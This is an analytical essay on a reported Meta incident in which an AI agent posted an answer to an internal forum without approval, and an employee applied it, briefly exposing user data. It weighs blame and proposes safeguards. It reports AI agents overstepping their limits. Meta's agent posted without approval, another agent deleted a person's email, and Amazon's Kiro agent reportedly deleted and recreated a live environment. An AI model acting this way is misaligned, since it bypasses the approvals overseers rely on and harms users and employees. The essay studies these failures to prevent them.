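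Logg and colleagues also tested 70 national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from either source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of laypeople, who had listened to it. A skilled engineer might be just as stubborn about a familiar system, but the asker had requested help and probably had a weaker opinion to defend. The weight given to advice is also a poor measure of the asker's behavior, since an engineer either applies a command or doesn't.

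Other experiments point the opposite way. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people forecast outcomes such as business students' success. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first seen the model's forecasts alongside the true results were less likely to choose the model, even though it was more accurate than people in every study. This held in the study closest to the asker's situation, where the alternative was another participant's judgment instead of one's own. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person err reliably lowered confidence in the person in only one.

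The two results are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and that in the earlier studies, participants who had seen no mistakes preferred the model or were indifferent. The asker might therefore have preferred the agent if they had seen only successes from Meta's agents, but on this evidence would have been more willing to take a colleague's word if they had watched those agents fail.

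### Comparisons that use language models

Those experiments involved simple algorithms and numerical forecasts. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared live conversations with ChatGPT to live conversations with people. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

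Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (*d* = 0.92) and its advice as more convincing (*d* = 0.91). Yet average donations did not differ significantly after advice from the chatbot (£25.80), advice from a person (£28.30), or no advice (£30.40).

If advice of either kind hardly changed the donations, the experiment is weak evidence that people follow both sources equally. Maier and colleagues suggest that the results may also have been similar because the advisers recommended similar amounts. When advisers named a figure, the average was £36.70 for the chatbot and £35.90 for people. Splitting a prize also has no correct answer, unlike most technical questions.

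An experiment by Leib and colleagues, which Maier and colleagues cite, is closer to the Meta case because the advice was bad. Advice that promoted dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a human or an AI. That supports Meta's second premise. In an experiment with economic games that Maier and colleagues also cite, people preferred human advice and behaved more generously after it than after AI advice. The research does not show a consistent preference for machines that would by itself explain the asker's decision.

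Even if Meta's engineers have a consistent automation bias, it might not be why this one acted on the answer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80 of 100 engineers would apply a certain answer if an agent posted it, and 70 would if a colleague did. If those 70 are all among the 80, only 10 of the 80 who followed the agent would have rejected the same answer from a colleague, so the chance that any one of them would have done so is one in eight. That chance would exceed one half only if fewer than 40 of the 100 would have followed the colleague.

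### Programmers copied bad answers before AI agents

Programmers have long used flawed answers from Stack Overflow, a public site where they answer one another's questions and vote on the replies. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) gave four Android programming tasks to 54 people, mostly students. Some could consult only Stack Overflow, and others only the official documentation.

| | Stack Overflow only | Official documentation only |
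|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a working solution | 67% | 40% |
| Working solutions that were secure | 18 of 35 (51.4%) | 18 of 21 (85.7%) |
| Working solutions that were insecure | 17 | 3 |

The two groups produced the same number of secure solutions. The Stack Overflow users also produced 14 more that worked but were insecure. People who could use any source read the documentation more than Stack Overflow, but they often pasted in code from the forum as the time limit approached. The 14 current or recent professionals in the study wrote working code slightly more often than the others, but their code was no more secure.

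One of the tasks somewhat resembles the exposure at Meta. Participants had to let other apps by the same developer use part of an app, and an easy but insecure solution opened that part to every app. If the agent's advice had a similar flaw, the asker could have seen the original problem disappear and had no reason to look further.

Flawed answers also reach finished products. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, searched 1.3 million Android apps for security-related code that matched snippets on Stack Overflow. They found such code in 15.4% of the apps, or roughly 200,000, and 97.9% of those contained at least one insecure snippet. Some developers may have taken the same code from elsewhere, so a match doesn't prove copying from the forum, but with this many matches the practice was clearly common.

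*A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums* (Bai, Akgul and Mazurek) examined why developers reuse insecure code. It surveyed 133 people whose public projects contained code resembling insecure Stack Overflow answers, and interviewed 15 of them. Most seemed aware that forum code could be insecure. The majority said they would have to learn more about security before they could check it properly, while others trusted their own ability to check it, cared more about getting the code to work, or thought security was somebody else's job. The study had no comparison group of developers who had avoided insecure code. Still, any of these reasons could lead an engineer to apply an agent's answer without having any special trust in machines.

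The Stack Overflow studies show that an engineer can easily make this kind of mistake with human advice, which makes Meta's second premise plausible. But none of them measured how readily programmers would have accepted the same answers from an AI, so they don't establish that programmers accept human and AI answers equally readily.

### What a colleague's reply would have revealed

The employee who asked the question might have followed the same answer if it had appeared word for word under a colleague's name, but a colleague who made the same mistake would probably have worded it differently. A human reply contains clues to how much a reader should rely on it. An agent's reply lacks some of these clues and imitates others.

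Reputation is the most obvious clue to whether an answer is right, though it may be less useful than it seems. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared 785 secure and 644 insecure answers on Stack Overflow. Voters gave the insecure answers higher average scores (14, compared with 5). Of the answers that askers had accepted, 45% were insecure. So were 26 of the 72 answers from "trusted users", the site's rank for people with very high reputations. These shares may have changed, since *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025) repeated six studies of the site with newer data and got significantly different results for four.

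A company forum can offer better evidence of a colleague's competence than votes. The asker may have known which team maintained the system, or which colleagues had fixed similar problems. An agent's reply comes with no such personal record, but if it appeared under the name of the engineer who invoked the agent, it would have gained credibility from that engineer's record.

A colleague's reply also suggests that they know at least something about the subject, because people who don't know the answer usually leave a question to others. An agent generally answers whenever someone asks it to, so its reply is weaker evidence that it knows the subject.

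Length and detail can mislead readers in a similar way. A busy engineer who writes several careful paragraphs has probably spent time on the question, but an agent can produce them in seconds. In the donation experiment, the chatbot averaged 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for the human advisers, and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often. These differences may have contributed to the higher ratings, but Maier and colleagues did not test whether they caused them.

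Good presentation can also make human advice more appealing. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) found that experts ranked language models' answers to questions about well-being above the top-voted answers on Reddit. The human answers could compete with the AI's once the researchers had subtly polished them. A fluent reply on a technical forum may likewise seem better than a colleague's hurried note containing the same fix.

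Hedging can warn a reader to check. A colleague might write that a fix is only a guess, or that the asker should try it on a test system first. Language models can hedge too, but in Okumura's experiment they were far less cautious when asked for practical advice. Nobody has reported whether the agent at Meta expressed any doubt.

A colleague may also mention having used the fix. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* reflects this difference by presenting the same facts and recommendations in a neutral, analytical style for AI and an informal, experience-based style for online communities. Unlike an analysis of why a command should work, a remark on a technical forum that it worked last week is a report of a test, though perhaps under different conditions.

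A colleague would expect to have to explain a suggestion that exposed user data, and perhaps to help repair the damage, which is a reason to test the suggestion or stay silent. The agent faced no such consequences, and the engineer who invoked it had not approved its post, though the asker may have assumed otherwise.

Other readers can correct a wrong answer from a person or an agent, but only if they have time before the asker acts on it. In The Register's *Java security plagued by crappy docs, complex APIs, bad advice* (2017), Josh Heyer, who managed Stack Overflow's community team, advised programmers to read the other answers and any warnings from earlier readers before applying a solution. An agent can reply before any knowledgeable colleague has opened the thread, so if the asker acted within minutes of the post, there may have been no other answers or warnings to read.

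## Was it the engineer's error or the company's?

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the agent's answer had "known better, or did other checks". That is probably true, but the incident probably also would not have happened if the agent had waited for approval before posting, and the engineer had no control over that. The engineer and the company can both be responsible, and the published facts do not show how much blame either deserves.

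### The case for holding the engineer responsible

According to Clayton, the agent only posted an answer, and the employee who had asked the question made the change. The employee could have ignored the answer, questioned it or waited, and presumably had some way to check it. Engineers with permission to change a system are normally responsible for the changes they make, wherever the idea came from.

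Looking for a responsible person also makes practical sense, because software can't be held accountable. Elish (2019) accepts this point in *Moral Crumple Zones*, though most of the article criticizes how people blame operators for accidents. But people other than the asker built the agent, made it able to post, and ran it on the question.

Clayton's remark is fairer in faulting the asker for skipping checks than for not knowing better. Skipping a check is usually a choice, but nobody can choose in the moment to know more, and someone who posts a question has already admitted to not knowing something. If the asker lacked knowledge that the job required, Meta shares the fault because it hired and trained its engineers.

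The remark about checks is fairer, but how fair depends on which checks Meta made possible. Dekker's *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* discusses ValuJet Flight 592, which crashed after oxygen generators in its cargo hold caught fire, killing 110 people. Prosecutors charged employees of a maintenance contractor, who had loaded the generators without protective shipping caps. But the instructions had required mechanics to distinguish "expired" generators from "expended" ones, and the site had no shipping caps. It would be similarly unfair to fault the asker for omitting a test that Meta's systems did not allow. Nobody has reported what tests were possible, or whether Meta had a rule about checking AI advice.

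### The case against "human error" as an explanation

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) contrasts two ways of thinking about accidents. Those who take the "person approach" blame accidents on individual failings such as carelessness or forgetfulness. Those who take the "system approach" expect people to make mistakes and ask why the defenses against those mistakes failed.

Reason compares the defenses to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, the unsafe acts of people working directly with the system. Others come from latent conditions, weaknesses that designers and managers created earlier and that may do no harm for years. Reason holds that nearly all accidents involve both.

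The little that is known about the Meta incident fits this model:

| Defense | How it failed |
|---|---|
| The invoking engineer sees the reply before anyone else | The agent posted it on the forum without approval |
| A footer identifies the reply as AI output | The asker applied the advice anyway, perhaps without noticing the footer |
| The asker checks the advice | Clayton implied that any checks were inadequate |
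| Meta's systems limit the effects of one change | Employees gained access they should not have had, and Meta's internal report mentioned additional issues |
| Someone notices the exposure and ends it | The access lasted almost two hours |

The asker's change was the active failure. The agent's ability to post without approval was a latent condition, and whatever allowed one employee's action to have such wide effects was probably another.

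A latent condition can cause more accidents without anyone becoming less careful. Suppose a wrong answer causes harm only if it gets past the engineer who ran the agent, the person who asked the question, and the limits built into the system. If each independently lets through one wrong answer in ten (an invented figure), one in 1,000 causes harm. If the agent starts posting directly, the engineer no longer filters its answers, and the rate rises tenfold to one in 100. After each incident, a spokesperson could still truthfully say that an employee should have checked the answer.

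Real defenses also affect one another. The invoking engineer did not review the answer, and if the asker assumed otherwise, the asker may have checked it less carefully.

Reason argues that organizations can find and fix latent conditions in advance, but that the specific mistakes people will make are often hard to foresee. This suggests that Meta was better placed than the asker to prevent the incident. The company had a warning of sorts in February, when the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email also acted without the required approval.

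However, the system approach can make an organization look guilty too easily, because after any accident an investigator can think of a defense that would have stopped it. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* notes that the assumptions in an accident model influence the results of the analysis. In the Domino model of the 1930s, four of the five steps leading to an injury focus mainly on the person. Given the same facts, an analyst using that model would probably blame the asker more, while one using Reason's would probably blame Meta more.

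Sidney Dekker's objection to "human error" applies more directly to Clayton's remark. *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) argues that saying what people could have done to prevent an accident does not explain why they acted as they did. Such statements can help people design safeguards, but investigators often offer them in place of an explanation. Clayton identified something that would have prevented the exposure, but it is still unknown why the asker didn't do it.

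Dekker also distinguishes between information that was present and information a person could realistically have taken in. After an airliner hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the manufacturer listed the instruments that would have shown the crew they were turning left. Dekker writes that such lists are a standard response to accidents but don't explain why the crew missed the turn. Clayton's reference to the disclaimer in the footer has the same weakness.

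Dekker counts "complacency" among the labels that only rename human error, and "automation bias" becomes another if the only evidence for it is that someone followed wrong advice. Critics of Meta can make a similar mistake. Dekker says that moving the blame from workers to their supervisors explains nothing either, and saying that Meta should have stopped the agent from posting is also a judgment in hindsight. An explanation would show why the arrangement seemed reasonable to the people who built it. They may have thought, for example, that an agent able only to write forum posts could do little damage.

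### Was the asker a "moral crumple zone"?

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. A presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading operators relied on instead was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about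 the clogging problem that started the accident. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the focus on them hid the decisions of designers, managers and regulators.

Clayton's statement resembles the commission's. Clayton stressed that the agent only answered a question, and that a better-informed or more careful engineer would have prevented the harm. In the remarks The Verge quoted, Clayton did not mention the missing approval. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicized accident, which is when Clayton spoke.

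The concept fits poorly in other respects. The operators at Three Mile Island faced an emergency with misleading instruments, while the asker, as far as anyone knows, could have declined to make the change. The press did not generally blame the asker either. The Verge attributed the incident to "a rogue AI" in its headline, and The Decoder did much the same. No outlet has named the asker or reported any punishment.

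Elish herself gives an example in which the operator escaped blame. In the 1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, which The New York Times attributed to a "computer mistake". By the time the cases became public, investigators had spent months on them and assigned the fault to the manufacturer. Meta made its public statement within days, without a published investigation, so readers had much less basis for dividing the blame.

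The employee who asked the question controlled the change to Meta's systems but not whether the agent posted, and probably not the additional issues. It may be fair to blame the employee for the change, but blaming them for the whole incident would create the mismatch between control and responsibility that Elish describes.

### Amazon's explanation of a similar mistake

An Amazon engineer also followed wrong AI advice at about the same time. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune article, reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. In one, shoppers could not check out or see their accounts and product prices for six hours. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites a reported 6.3 million lost orders from an outage on March 5, apparently the same one.

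The Financial Times reported that Amazon had called a mandatory meeting about the outages. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of the story, internal documents described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure had spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting, Roytburg writes, and someone had removed the reference to AI from the later one.

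CNBC also obtained internal documents. According to Roytburg's summary of CNBC's reporting, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI. He wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to deployments affecting the most critical parts of the site. This means Amazon would deliberately make those changes harder to release.

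Amazon disputed much of this coverage in a public statement. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon called this a user error and said its systems had allowed the error to have a "broader impact than it should have". It described the meeting as a routine review and denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

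The denial and the Treadwell memo can both be accurate, because extra friction for every change to a critical system would apply to all engineers, not only those who use AI. Either way, Roytburg thought, the message to engineers was that AI-assisted changes would now get more scrutiny.

Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept. Amazon itself said the engineer's error began with wrong advice from an AI tool. The claim makes sense only if "cause" refers to whatever let the error spread. Amazon did not say which incident involved the AI advice, so the advice may have had nothing to do with the six-hour outage.

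Because the wiki was outdated, even an obvious check might not have helped the engineer. Looking up the answer in the company's own documentation could have led to the same page, which would have seemed to confirm the advice. It is unknown whether Meta's agent also relied on an old document.

Amazon had given a similar explanation for an outage in December 2025. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, and the agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon called the outage "user error, not AI error" because the employee involved had broader permissions than expected, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Meta similarly pointed out that a human could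 also have given the bad advice.

Yet Amazon responded to the December outage partly by requiring peer review for access to live systems. It would have had little reason to impose this on everyone if it believed one careless employee was the whole problem. After the March incident, it said it had updated its internal guidance.

Both companies blamed a user, but Amazon also explained where the wrong advice came from and admitted that its systems had made the error worse. Meta's public remarks contain no such admission, although its internal report mentioned other issues, according to press accounts. If Meta's systems also let a small mistake spread too far, Amazon's description of its incident would fit Meta's almost exactly.

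Reason writes that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. Two similar mistakes at two companies within a few weeks are some evidence that the asker was not unusually careless, but this evidence is weak because reporters were looking for AI failures, not for cases that ended without harm.

### Pressure to use AI at Meta

Meta was pressing its employees to use AI when the incident happened. In a November 2025 memo, Janelle Gale, its head of people, told staff that from 2026 their performance reviews would consider their "AI-driven impact" (HR Grapevine, *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026*, 2025). The memo made AI use a core expectation and promised rewards for exceptional results. *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the policy was fully active by early February.

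The company also changed what its performance reviews rewarded. Fortune's *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (2026) describes a system with two review cycles and two bonus payments a year. Carefully checking an answer takes effort but usually produces nothing a reviewer can see, so a system focused on output could discourage it. The system could also encourage checking if reviewers counted a serious incident against the person who caused it. The published descriptions do not show which effect was stronger.

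Some employees competed over how much AI they used. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, describes an internal leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which tracked how many tokens (the units of text that AI models process) Meta's more than 85,000 employees used. An employee built it independently, so it is better evidence of the company's culture than of its policy. The press reported on it in April, after the incident, and Munis's account does not establish whether it was running when the asker made the change.

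One Amazon employee described "so much pressure" to use AI tools, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026). Amazon had told staff that their token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several employees believed that managers watched it anyway. Engadget reported that Amazon's leadership had also set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro. Meta had made AI use a formal part of reviews, so its employees had at least as much reason to feel pressure.

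There is less evidence on layoffs and workload. People Matters reported that Meta cut around 600 roles in its AI groups, and that Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, told staff the cuts would give those who remained "a greater scope of impact". That could mean more work for each person, but nobody has reported that the asker belonged to one of those groups. Roytburg also cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by the software company ActivTrak. After workers adopted AI tools, their time on email and messaging more than doubled, and their uninterrupted work time fell by 9%. An engineer with less uninterrupted time might check answers less, but the analysis did not measure that.

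No published source connects the performance reviews, the leaderboard, the layoffs or anyone's workload to the asker's decision. The reviews may better explain why the other engineer used an agent on a colleague's question, since the policy rewarded that kind of behavior. According to ITPro, the asker had hoped for advice from colleagues and did not ask for an AI answer. Encouraging people to use AI is also different from encouraging them to use it without checking.

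Dekker warns against building too much on this kind of background. Investigators of the Cali crash partly attributed the crew's errors to hurry after a departure almost two hours late. They supported this with remarks from more than half an hour of cockpit conversation. Dekker objects that each remark had its own context and that the investigators created the connection between them. A memo from November, a change to the bonus system and a leaderboard reported in April could likewise make a persuasive story about an engineer under pressure, even if the employee who asked the question had plenty of time and never thought about performance reviews.

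### Why both can be responsible

Finding fault with the company does not reduce the engineer's fault by the same amount. If either a check by the person who asked the question or a working approval step would have prevented the exposure, then it happened only because both were missing.

As Dekker recounts, Paul Fitts and his colleague Jones found in 1947 that pilots confused the handles for the flaps and the landing gear because the two looked and felt alike and were next to each other. A pilot who pulled the wrong handle had made a mistake, and so had whoever designed the cockpit. Training might have made that pilot more careful, but changing the handles would help everyone who flew the plane. Posting an AI answer where colleagues normally reply may be a similarly confusing design.

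The asker and the company also had different responsibilities. The asker had to judge one change with the information available at the time. Meta was responsible for what its agents could post, how much damage one change could do, and whether checking was quick enough that employees would bother. Meta's responsibility is larger because it affects every employee who receives an answer from an agent. As discussed earlier, the engineer spends time on a check while others bear most of the loss from skipping it, and only the company can change that.

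The asker would deserve more of the blame if they knew the change affected sensitive data and skipped a one-minute check. Meta would deserve more if the change looked routine and no practical test existed. It would also deserve more if the asker reasonably believed the invoking engineer had approved the answer, because Meta's software had created that false impression.

Dekker would object to this division. He says that seeing human error as a cause is almost totally irreconcilable with seeing it as a symptom, and argues that an organization cannot punish people and learn from their mistakes at the same time. Reason is more moderate. He reports that investigators judged about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance to be blameless, but he also wants organizations to agree on a line between blameless and blameworthy conduct. Reason's position is more convincing here, since Meta could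 expect the asker to explain the change and help repair the damage without punishing them.

Dekker is still right that fear of blame makes people less willing to report what went wrong. The asker knows best what they believed when making the change, and an engineer at Meta who read Clayton's statement might hesitate to be frank about a similar mistake.

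## What would have prompted a check or limited the damage?

Safeguards on the change would probably have helped more than measures aimed at the employee who made it. In experiments, measures that make people more careful with AI advice have modest effects, and people still follow many wrong answers. Software that blocks a dangerous access change works even if the engineer isn't paying attention. However, nobody outside Meta knows what the employee changed, so it is impossible to say which safeguards would have applied.

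### Making people think before they accept

A "cognitive forcing function" interrupts people as they make a decision so that they think it through instead of accepting the first plausible answer. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs do this in medicine.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw it at once, with an explanation.

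When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. Under the forcing designs, those figures were 48% and 27%. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than simply waiting.

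Forcing did not, however, improve performance across all the questions, most of which the AI got right. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and the more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

That experiment is now mostly of historical interest because its AI was simulated and offered short, simple suggestions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on longer output from a language model. Its 214 participants reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five workplace writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

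People who examined the assumptions accepted flawed work least often, but the difference from people who had answered no questions was not significant. Their only significant advantage was over the group that considered changes to a step. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers found that the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the group with no questions. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result when it credits the assumptions questions with reducing overreliance. Each group had only 45 to 60 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

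Deciding first would also have been awkward for the asker, who may have had no answer to commit to. It would be more practical for an engineer to write down who should be able to see the data after the change, then compare that list with who actually can, though neither experiment tested anything like this.

### Saying how sure the answer is

Unlike a standing disclaimer, a statement of doubt that appears only with some answers could tell the reader which ones to check.

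Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no questions. Most participants also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For one group, the researchers began some of the answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". That group agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time and got 72.8% of the questions right. People who saw the AI's answers without such phrases agreed 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% right. People who saw no AI answers got 74.2% right, about the same as the group that saw the phrases.

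The phrases also seem to have prompted checks. Participants in that group reported searching the internet themselves on 34.1% of the questions where the AI expressed doubt and 23.0% of those where it did not. This is more relevant to the asker than a change in trust, because searching is a form of verification. But when the AI expressed doubt and was wrong, participants still gave its wrong answer about 48% of the time.

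Impersonal wording, such as "It's unclear, but", had weaker effects. The first-person version made people less willing to use the system (an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25). A company trying to get its employees to use AI agents may not welcome that.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". Both experiments used models that are now old, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also cites several studies in which stated uncertainty helped people recognize unreliable advice or rely on it less.

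The method works only if the agent expresses doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong. If Meta's agent had no sign that its answer was flawed, it would not have expressed doubt. If an agent hedged every answer, the hedges would be no more useful than a footer for identifying which answers need checking.

### Making the check cheap

Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing instead of helping readers find the error. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a language model. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

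| What came with the answer | Agreed when the answer was wrong | Agreed when the answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Explanation only | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Sources only | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Both | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement whether the answer was right or wrong. Sources alone helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but adding an explanation removed most of that benefit when the answer was wrong.

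Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of that gap may be because careful people open more links. Participants who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question.

The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, unlike the outdated wiki behind the wrong advice at Amazon.

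*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* argues, plausibly, that explanations often fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. Participants looked for the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. In some versions the AI highlighted its proposed route, so a wrong answer appeared as a line running through a wall. Highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where finding the route without help was hard, but not in the small or medium ones. Written directions ("left, left, up") were tedious to follow and did no better than no explanation.

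An agent's explanation of why a command should work resembles the written directions. For an access change, the equivalent of the highlighted route would be a list of everyone who could then open the data. An engineer could see that the list was far too long without understanding why the command produced it.

### Accountability and training

Holding people responsible for accuracy gives them a reason to check, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots. A later look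 at their data suggested that it mattered whether the pilots themselves felt accountable.

Neither experiment involved a language model. The asker was more like the pilots than the students, since engineers are normally accountable for the changes they make, so another reminder of that responsibility might have made little difference.

Training has somewhat better support. In another experiment from the NASA project, Skitka had 144 students perform the simulated flight task, alone or in pairs, with an aid that gave six false directives. Students told only that they *could* check the aid against their instruments followed an average of 3.84 of the six. Those told they *must* check followed an average of 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Students who had also learned about commission errors and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59.

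Adding the word "Verify" to every directive made no difference, which suggests that adding an instruction to a footer may not help either. Even the students whose training succeeded still followed 43% of the false directives shortly after the lesson. More recently, the physicians with 20 hours of training on language models still did worse when GPT-4o's recommendations contained errors.

### Following one access change through the safeguards

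Kahn and colleagues include users, technical design and organizations among the influences on automation bias. Changes to technical design or organizations could also limit the harm from a mistake unrelated to that bias. The following example is invented.

An engineer's weekly report fails because the program that builds it can't read a table. The engineer asks for help on a forum, and an agent recommends giving read access to a group called "reporting". This would fix the report, but the group contains several other groups, with 4,000 employees in all, only 12 of whom need the table. The table also holds users' email addresses.

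**Approval before posting.** The forum could hold the agent's reply as a draft until the engineer who invoked the agent approves it. The software would have to enforce this rule, since neither Meta's agent nor the one that deleted Summer Yue's email waited for approval. In the example, an engineer who knows the group's membership would reject the draft. An engineer from another team might approve it because the fix looks sensible. The asker might then trust the answer more because a colleague had approved it.

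Before making the change, the system could do a **dry run** and display the result: "4,000 people will gain access to this table." The asker expected about a dozen, and so would have good reason to stop. This check takes seconds and does not require the asker to doubt the agent. It fails if the asker clicks past the message, or if the system counts "reporting" as one group instead of counting the people in it.

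**Automatic rejection.** A company can write its data rules into the software that applies changes. One rule might be that no group of more than 50 people can read users' contact details without the privacy team's approval. The software would block any change that broke this rule, however confident the engineer was. But if nobody has marked a table as holding user data, the software can't apply the rule to it, and the change goes through.

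Meta could require **a second reviewer** from the team that owns the table to approve the change. A second person doesn't always help. In Skitka's study, pairs of students followed as many false directives as students working alone, but the second student in each pair watched the same display while doing multiplication problems. A reviewer who knows the data and can see the dry run's result should have a better chance of noticing that 4,000 people is too many.

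The company might use another AI as the reviewer to save time, but false assurances can make an AI reviewer miss flaws. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in 916 pairs of functions, each consisting of a vulnerable version and its repaired version, and added notes from a code-analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, which reduced the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposed problem.

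Prompt instructions did not reliably make the models more skeptical. One model's accuracy rose by 12 points when it verified each note in a separate step and was then shown which notes had failed. The gain for a second model was smaller and not significant. An AI reviewer might similarly accept the first agent's assurance that "only the reporting team will see this". It would be safer to have the reviewer look up the group's membership before it reads the advice.

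**Gradual rollout.** "Canarying" means applying a change to a small part of a system and watching for trouble before extending it. Meta's *Trust But Canary* (2026), a podcast episode published the month after the incident, covers how the company uses canarying, progressive rollouts and health checks to make configuration changes safely. According to its introduction, AI increases the need for safeguards as it speeds up developers' work. The introduction also describes incident reviews that focus on improving systems instead of blaming people, a different emphasis from Clayton's public remarks.

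In the example, the first stage might give access to 1% of the group, or 40 people, for half an hour. If an alarm then stopped the rollout, the exposure would be 20 person-hours, compared with 8,000 if all 4,000 people had access for two hours. But an ordinary health check might not raise an alarm, because it detects crashes and failed requests, and a table that too many people can read causes neither. The company would need a check designed for access, such as an alert when people outside the owning team open the table for the first time. Even a successful staged rollout would expose the data to some of the 40 people.

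To make reversal fast, the system could save the previous permissions so that anyone on call can restore them with one command. It could also end new access automatically after an hour unless someone confirms it. In the example, automatic expiry would cut the exposure from 8,000 person-hours to 4,000, and a reversal after ten minutes would cut it to about 670. Neither can undo what someone has already read or copied, so the company would still need a record of who opened the table.

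The dry run and automatic rejection look most useful in this example because they act before anyone gains access and don't depend on a person recognizing bad advice. But they might not have helped in the real incident if, for instance, the asker moved data to a less restricted place without changing any permissions.

It is also unclear which of these safeguards Meta already had in the systems involved. An employee made the change, so Meta's ordinary controls on employees' changes should have applied. Those controls may not have covered this kind of change, or one of them may have failed and been among the additional issues in Meta's internal report.

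### What the safeguards cost

The most obvious drawback of reviewing every access change is delay. Suppose a company makes 1,000 access changes a month, five of them dangerous, and a review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 333 hours a month, not counting the time engineers spend waiting.

Reviewers would also see 199 harmless changes for every dangerous one, and many would probably start approving requests without reading them. The company would then be paying for reviews that didn't protect it. Engineers who counted on the reviewer might also check their own work less carefully, so a change could get less scrutiny than it would without a reviewer.

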